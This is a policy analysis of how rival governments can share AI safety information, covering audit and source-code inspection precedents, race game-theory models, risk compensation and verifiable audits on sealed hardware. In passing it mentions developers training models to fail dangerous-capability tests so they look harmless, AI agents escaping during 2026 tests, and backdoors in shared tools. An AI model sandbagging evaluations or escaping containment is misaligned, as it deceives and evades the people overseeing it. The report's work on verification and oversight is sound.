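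In May 2023, the PCAOB (2023) reported that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In each of these seven audits, the inspectors believed the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This doesn't mean the companies' accounts were false. The sample was small and inspectors look for riskier audits, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such deficiencies are in Chinese audits generally. The board said the results resembled those of first inspections elsewhere. In November 2023, it fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million, partly because staff at two of them had cheated on internal training tests.

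Beijing may also have kept some sensitive companies out of inspectors' reach. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure reduced what China risked by letting inspectors return every year, though it doesn't undo what the inspectors saw in 2022.

China's securities regulator presented the result as a success for cooperation. One official said experience had shown that the two countries could satisfy both legal systems, according to comments published by Mondo Visione, a financial news service. In the American account, the threat mattered more. The timing supports that account, since China had resisted for most of the previous twenty years but agreed less than two years after the law passed. Chinese officials may still have needed the view-only procedure to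 make the agreement acceptable at home.

The agreement has lasted, though Americans have become suspicious again. In February, Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) reported that SEC chair Paul Atkins wanted the board's new members to look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board since the agreement. Inspectors had to work from Hong Kong in 2022 but could now work on the mainland, which suggests that China had become more comfortable with them.

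### When inspection worked

| Case | Leverage | Place | Who sees what | What may leave the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Western software | Approval to sell | Secure rooms, often the company's own | Testing laboratories working for Russian agencies read source code | Findings, but no code |
| Microsoft's centres | Government purchases | Microsoft's premises | Government officials read source code | Conclusions, but no code |
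| Britain and Huawei | A place in British phone networks | A secure centre that Huawei owned | Vetted staff read source code and test equipment | Reports to the government, phone companies and Huawei, with a public summary |
| US and Chinese auditors | Access to American stock markets | Hong Kong, later Shanghai | American inspectors read complete audit files | Copies, except of view-only material, and public reports |

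The American audit inspections and the British centre gave the governments that demanded access the most useful information. In both, the company or its home government had something to lose and a way to comply without letting sensitive material circulate freely. Inspectors could also choose what to look at, and they reported even embarrassing findings. Russia had leverage too, but it couldn't persuade Symantec that the people reading the code were independent.

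Pressure for access has to affect whoever can authorize it. Russia could deal directly with software companies because their own governments had little power to stop them. Chinese auditors couldn't open their files without Beijing's permission, so punishing the auditors alone would probably have achieved nothing. The 2020 US law worked because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to keep raising money in New York. An EU fine on an American AI developer may fail if Washington has forbidden the disclosure, because the fine would hurt the company but might not give the US government enough reason to change its mind.

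The audit board had also defined complete access as choosing which audits to inspect, seeing unredacted files, and conducting direct interviews. It then tested China on the hardest cases before withdrawing the threat. The Commission could similarly state in advance what an evaluator must be able to do with a model, then ask for that access to the model it worries about most.

But an audit file is easier to inspect than an AI model. It describes finished work, and a Chinese company's rivals gain little from learning how its auditor checked the accounts. An inspector of a frontier model may learn things that would help a competitor or a hacker, as Russia's reviewers could.

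Congress shortened the waiting period for delisting companies from three years to two in December 2022, which let the board press China harder if access deteriorated. But the threat was useful only until it was carried out, because a company that has left New York no longer has to let American inspectors see its auditor's new files. A government that bans a foreign AI model for lack of access faces the same problem, since the developer then has less reason to grant access.

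## What can be shared without helping a rival

A rival gains little from a company's audit files but could learn a lot from some parts of an AI developer's safety protocol. Other parts, such as the definition of "serious incident", are harmless because they don't help anyone build anything. A government deciding what information may leave the country therefore has to judge each kind separately.

### Four risks in four areas of safety work

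*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic attempt to do this, with the United States and China as its main example. The 22 authors considered four ways in which cooperation on safety could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more useful.
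- It could help the rival catch up with the country in the lead.
- It could expose other secrets. Two countries that study how AI might attack their power grids may have to tell each other how they protect those grids.
- It could give a hostile partner a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of safety work against each risk. One area, which they call "protocols", covers agreed procedures and definitions, such as standards for safety frameworks or incident reports. The table calls this area "written standards" because it is much narrower than a developer's whole safety protocol.

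| Area | Advances AI generally | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

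Bucknall and colleagues concluded that written standards and verification suit cooperation between rivals better than evaluations and infrastructure do, though they did not advise against working on the last two.

Written standards scored best because they mostly contain common knowledge. Countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident without describing any actual incident. They could even agree on how to protect model weights while keeping their own security measures secret, as they have long done with encryption standards. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes push for standards that favour themselves.

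Verification means checking a claim, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. The two sides can agree beforehand on what the check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries photographed one another's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre may also notice its security systems, and a partner that helps design the checking tool could add a hidden way to fake compliance. Publishing the tool's code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make it harder to hide.

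Infrastructure means shared computers and software. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research could also train a military model. Sharing software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, probably reveals very little.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how much past cooperation helped a rival. Many also depend on the partners choosing their subject carefully. Written standards carry minimal risk partly because negotiators can avoid anything sensitive, which also limits what they learn from each other. For example, an agreed form for incident reports is safe to share, but a foreign government learns much more from a completed report.

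The table also omits benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues left for later research, and doesn't show how much weight each risk deserves. A country in the lead will worry most about helping its rival catch up, while one that depends on foreign chips may worry more about sabotage, as China did when it questioned Nvidia about backdoors.

Differences within an area can matter more than differences between areas. A test for biased answers reveals few secrets, but a test of whether a model can break into a power station may reveal many. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction within dangerous-capability testing, saying that some of this research is in every country's interest but that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

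### Why evaluations are hard to share

Foreign governments ask for evaluations more than anything else in the table, and the methods are often as sensitive as the results. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers need tricks like this, or they may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. But developers can use the same trick to improve their products, and some have put this instruction into their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to build that ability, by showing whether their latest model is closer to it.

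Tests about weapons contain dangerous knowledge because graders need the correct answers. Researchers who run or publish such studies may accidentally break national-security laws or weapons treaties, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers often measure how much a model helps with a harmless task instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. These tests are easier to share, but they don't show whether the model would help as much with the dangerous task.

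Public tests have a similar limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's results on 408 multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. The test's designers left out anything too sensitive to publish. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 102 right. The report cautions that a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. A government that receives only this score learns something about the model's background knowledge but little about how dangerous the model is.

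A test also loses value as it circulates, because every additional institute that holds the questions makes a leak more likely. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions without having seen them, spread evenly through the test, and 50 of the questions then leak into its training data. If it memorises those 50 and answers 20 of the others, it scores 70. A developer that knows the questions could also train its model to fail them, so that the model looks harmless.

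Keeping a test's questions private protects the test but leaves outsiders unable to judge it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from 33 private questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or something harder. It recommends publishing one sample question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. A single question would tell outsiders a lot about the kind of test it is while compromising very little of it.

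Detailed test results can show attackers where a model is weak. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, withholds each model's results against each type of attack because a published result can't be taken back (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). A foreign safety institute could use these details to decide which safeguards need fixing, so developers often have the most reason to withhold the most useful results.

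### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

A rival can also learn from test results how far ahead a developer is. Knowing this might make the rival give up, or it might make both sides hurry. Several researchers have used game theory to work out when each is likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

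A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
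|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, publishing capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. If they are public, a strong team also cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind. In the bottom row, publication lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Skill matters less there, so even strong teams cut corners when they can't see their rival's capabilities. Publication lets a team with a clear lead see that it is ahead, so it can be careful.

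The 0% column has little practical use because it applies only when teams don't know even their own capability, and a developer that evaluates its models no longer meets that condition. The choice about disclosure is therefore between the last two columns.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In its model of two states, luck also matters, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)), where e is about 2.718. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 50% if *m* is 0, 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10.

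The paper found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very decisive. In its main example, private knowledge becomes safer once *m*, which measures how decisive small leads are, rises above about 6. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, and a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

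They illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view, the United States knew it was only slightly behind and sped up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they can't show whether it is right.

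The case for secrecy depends mainly on whether a lead in AI is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat expectations of rapid progress as a sign that states think it is, which would be a reason for secrecy now. In 2023 they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and progress since then has made that much less reassuring. But rapid progress doesn't make a small lead decisive if rivals progress just as fast. The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones, and neither country has yet gained a decisive advantage from being ahead.

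Another assumption that fits AI badly is Armstrong and colleagues' premise that only the winner can cause a disaster. Agents from several developers escaped during tests in 2026. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied a version in which the loser's safety matters. In that version, both states invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This strengthens the case for helping a rival contain its models even if the rival never takes the lead.

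Both models also describe a single contest in which nobody can make a deal or respond to cheating. When rivals can do those things, secrecy has another drawback. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that keep adjusting their speed. The leader can race to a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarizing recent work, reports that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. A firm won't pause for long if it suspects that its rival is secretly ahead.

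*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human participants that fear of a careless rival matters. Participants became more likely to choose unsafe development after their competitor had done so. Their general taste for risk didn't significantly predict their choices once the experimenters controlled for the course of the race. The result suggests that credible evidence of a rival's caution could matter more than details of its model's abilities, though a national government may not behave like a participant in a simple game.

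### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader could also share knowledge to persuade a rival to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a deal between two states. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both. Enough discoveries lead to "transformative AI", which gives a lasting advantage to whichever state reaches it first. Neither state knows how many discoveries that will take.

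Under the deal, the state that is behind does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it passes an older one to the other state, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. The leader gets to transformative AI first, the other state gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

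When the prize for winning is large and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a state one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win. If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because it will probably win anyway. Both states accept the deal only when the gap is two discoveries.

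Paying the other state to stay out of the race can work too, but it fails in some cases where sharing knowledge succeeds. Payments don't stop the gap from growing, and once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to pay. The other state can foresee this and refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the other state close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager found that, under some conditions, the deal can survive even if one side can't observe whether the other is complying.

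A deal in which the leading country shares older AI discoveries with a rival that agrees not to develop the most powerful models has been compared to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI version would be harder to negotiate. The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel, but nothing in their announcements suggests that China would give up developing the most powerful models in return for older American discoveries. Nobody can count AI discoveries precisely enough to say whether the leader is one, two or three ahead. The deal would also deliberately make the rival more capable, so it suits a leader that wants restraint more than one that mainly wants to keep its rival weak.

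### When a safer method leads to more use

Stafford and Trager assume that a state can use the discoveries it receives without risking accidents, because the leader has already tested them. Real safety methods usually reduce the danger without removing it, and people who feel safer may take more risks, which economists call risk compensation.

Suppose a country runs AI agents in one power network, with a 10% chance of a serious accident over a year. A rival then shares a safety method that halves the risk to 5% per network. If the country increases its use of agents by 50%, the total risk is 1.5 × 5%, or 7.5%. If it doubles their use, the risk returns to about 10%. If it more than doubles their use, accidents become more likely than they were before the rival shared the method.

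The method may also make the agents better at something harmful, such as hacking. Suppose that harm is as bad as two more percentage points of accident risk:

| Change in use | Accident risk | Including the cost of added capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 7% |
| Up by half | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Doubled | 10% | 12% |
| Tripled | 15% | 17% |

Once the two points of risk from added capability are counted, sharing lowers the total risk only if use grows by less than 60%, since 1.6 × 5% + 2% = 10%. If the added capability added six points instead, sharing would raise the risk even if use didn't grow. These sums are slightly too high when use grows, because they count the chance of two accidents twice. They also leave out the benefits of using more AI. Those benefits go mostly to the country using it, while an escaped agent can do damage anywhere.

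In a race, a safety method that slightly lowers the risk of disaster can abruptly change what rivals deploy. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two rivals that can wait, deploy a weaker technology they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. In one example, one rival is ahead and enmity is fairly low. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster each time, both rivals can wait. Between about 17% and 20%, only the leader deploys anything, and it chooses the weaker version. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have.

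A safety method that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, but one that cut it to nearly zero would still help, because even reckless use would then be fairly safe. Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements are more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high. Bitter rivals already take most of the risks they can, so they have less caution to abandon.

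It is probably rare for a safety method to increase total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, which the group turned into an interactive tool with Trager's help. Risk compensation usually cancels part of a safety method's benefit, as with seat belts, and competition can cancel all of it. In the model, total risk can rise above its original level, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

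Outside safety work adds protection if a developer has already fixed how much it will deploy, but a developer that decides afterwards can respond by doing less safety work itself or taking more risk, as *Notes on risk compensation* explains. A government could therefore ask a foreign developer to commit to limits on a model's use before sharing the safety method. The developer could break its promise, but an increase in use is often easier to observe than a change in how carefully engineers work.

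Sharing a safety method may do more than prevent accidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing ways to keep AI under control signals a wish to avoid a race, and that other states would probably adopt a method that worked. It cites the American decision to tell Moscow about locks for nuclear weapons as a precedent. The signal is strongest when the sender gives up something valuable by sharing the method, but the sender then also has the most reason to keep it.

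### Ways to share less than everything

Governments can often disclose some information without disclosing everything. Ordinary inspection is especially awkward for AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. AI fits both descriptions, so inspectors would need to see a lot, much of it sensitive. More useful methods let inspectors check one fact while revealing little else.

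| Method | What stays hidden | What the recipient can establish | Use on AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results without test questions | Questions, answers and attack methods | Overall results, if it trusts the tester | Common in published reports |
| Same test, run separately | Each side's private models | Whether both sides run the test in the same way | Joint exercises by AI safety institutes |
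| Secure room | Anything outside the room, though visitors remember what they read | What the documents or model show during the visit | METR's work inside Anthropic is close, but METR isn't a foreign government |
| Verifiable audit | Weights and test questions | That a particular model got a particular result | Prototypes |
| Incident summary | The model and most of the developer's methods | Details it can check in its own records | OpenAI's reports to Australia; the US–China channel has yet to prove itself |

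A tester can withhold its questions and still publish much of its work. The plan in *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models give away dangerous biomedical information, is to publish descriptions of its 24 scenarios, the marking rules, the analysis code and the overall results, but to show the sensitive prompts and answers only to approved researchers. Outsiders could check the design and the arithmetic but not whether the hidden prompts match their descriptions. The tester could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full test beforehand, to prove later that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

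When two countries run the same test separately, neither has to show its models to the other, but either could lie about its score. They could first test a model with published weights to check whether they run the test the same way. If both got 60% on that model and one later reported 5% on its own secret model, the other could probably rule out a difference in method, but it still wouldn't know whether the 5% was true.

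Verifiable audits try to solve that problem with special hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The developer loads its model into the sealed environment, and the auditor loads the test.
2. The hardware runs the test without showing the weights to the auditor or the questions to the developer.
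3. The hardware signs a statement of which model and test it ran and what the result was, and the statement goes into a public register.

A customer could later check whether the model answering their questions is the one that passed. British inspectors often couldn't make the equivalent check on Huawei's equipment.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a related test in which the developer and the tester would learn nothing from each other except the final result. Because the developer wouldn't see the questions, it couldn't train its model to behave well on them specifically. Engineers have built a prototype of such a test with existing hardware. Bucknall and colleagues also cite an early trial by OpenMined, which develops privacy software, as evidence that testers can keep their questions secret.

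Companies are starting to run language models inside sealed hardware to protect their model weights and their customers' questions. Microsoft offers such a service and publishes which versions it has approved, and Anthropic has published a design of its own, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). These services show that the basic technology works, but not that two hostile governments would trust it.

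Trust in the hardware is the hardest part to establish because it depends on who makes the chips. A Chinese developer is unlikely to load its secret weights into an American chip that Beijing suspects of having a backdoor, and Washington would object to a Chinese chip for the same reason. The two countries could design the hardware together, but their engineers might then have to explain how their existing chips work, which is one of the risks Bucknall and colleagues identified.

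Even hardware that works as designed can reveal more than intended if the tester asks enough questions. Twenty yes-or-no results can distinguish between more than a million possibilities, so the two sides would have to limit the number of tests. Sealed tests also work better with automatic marking than with open-ended attacks, in which an expert reads each answer before deciding what to try next. A signed result proves only that the test ran correctly, so the hardware will certify a useless score if the test is too easy or misses the danger.

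The recipient of an incident summary can check it against its own logs without special hardware, but the sender can still leave out an embarrassing cause.

Rival countries could first try a verifiable audit on a model with published weights. A leak would then do the developer no harm, and both countries could repeat the test on ordinary hardware to check whether the sealed hardware had given the correct result.
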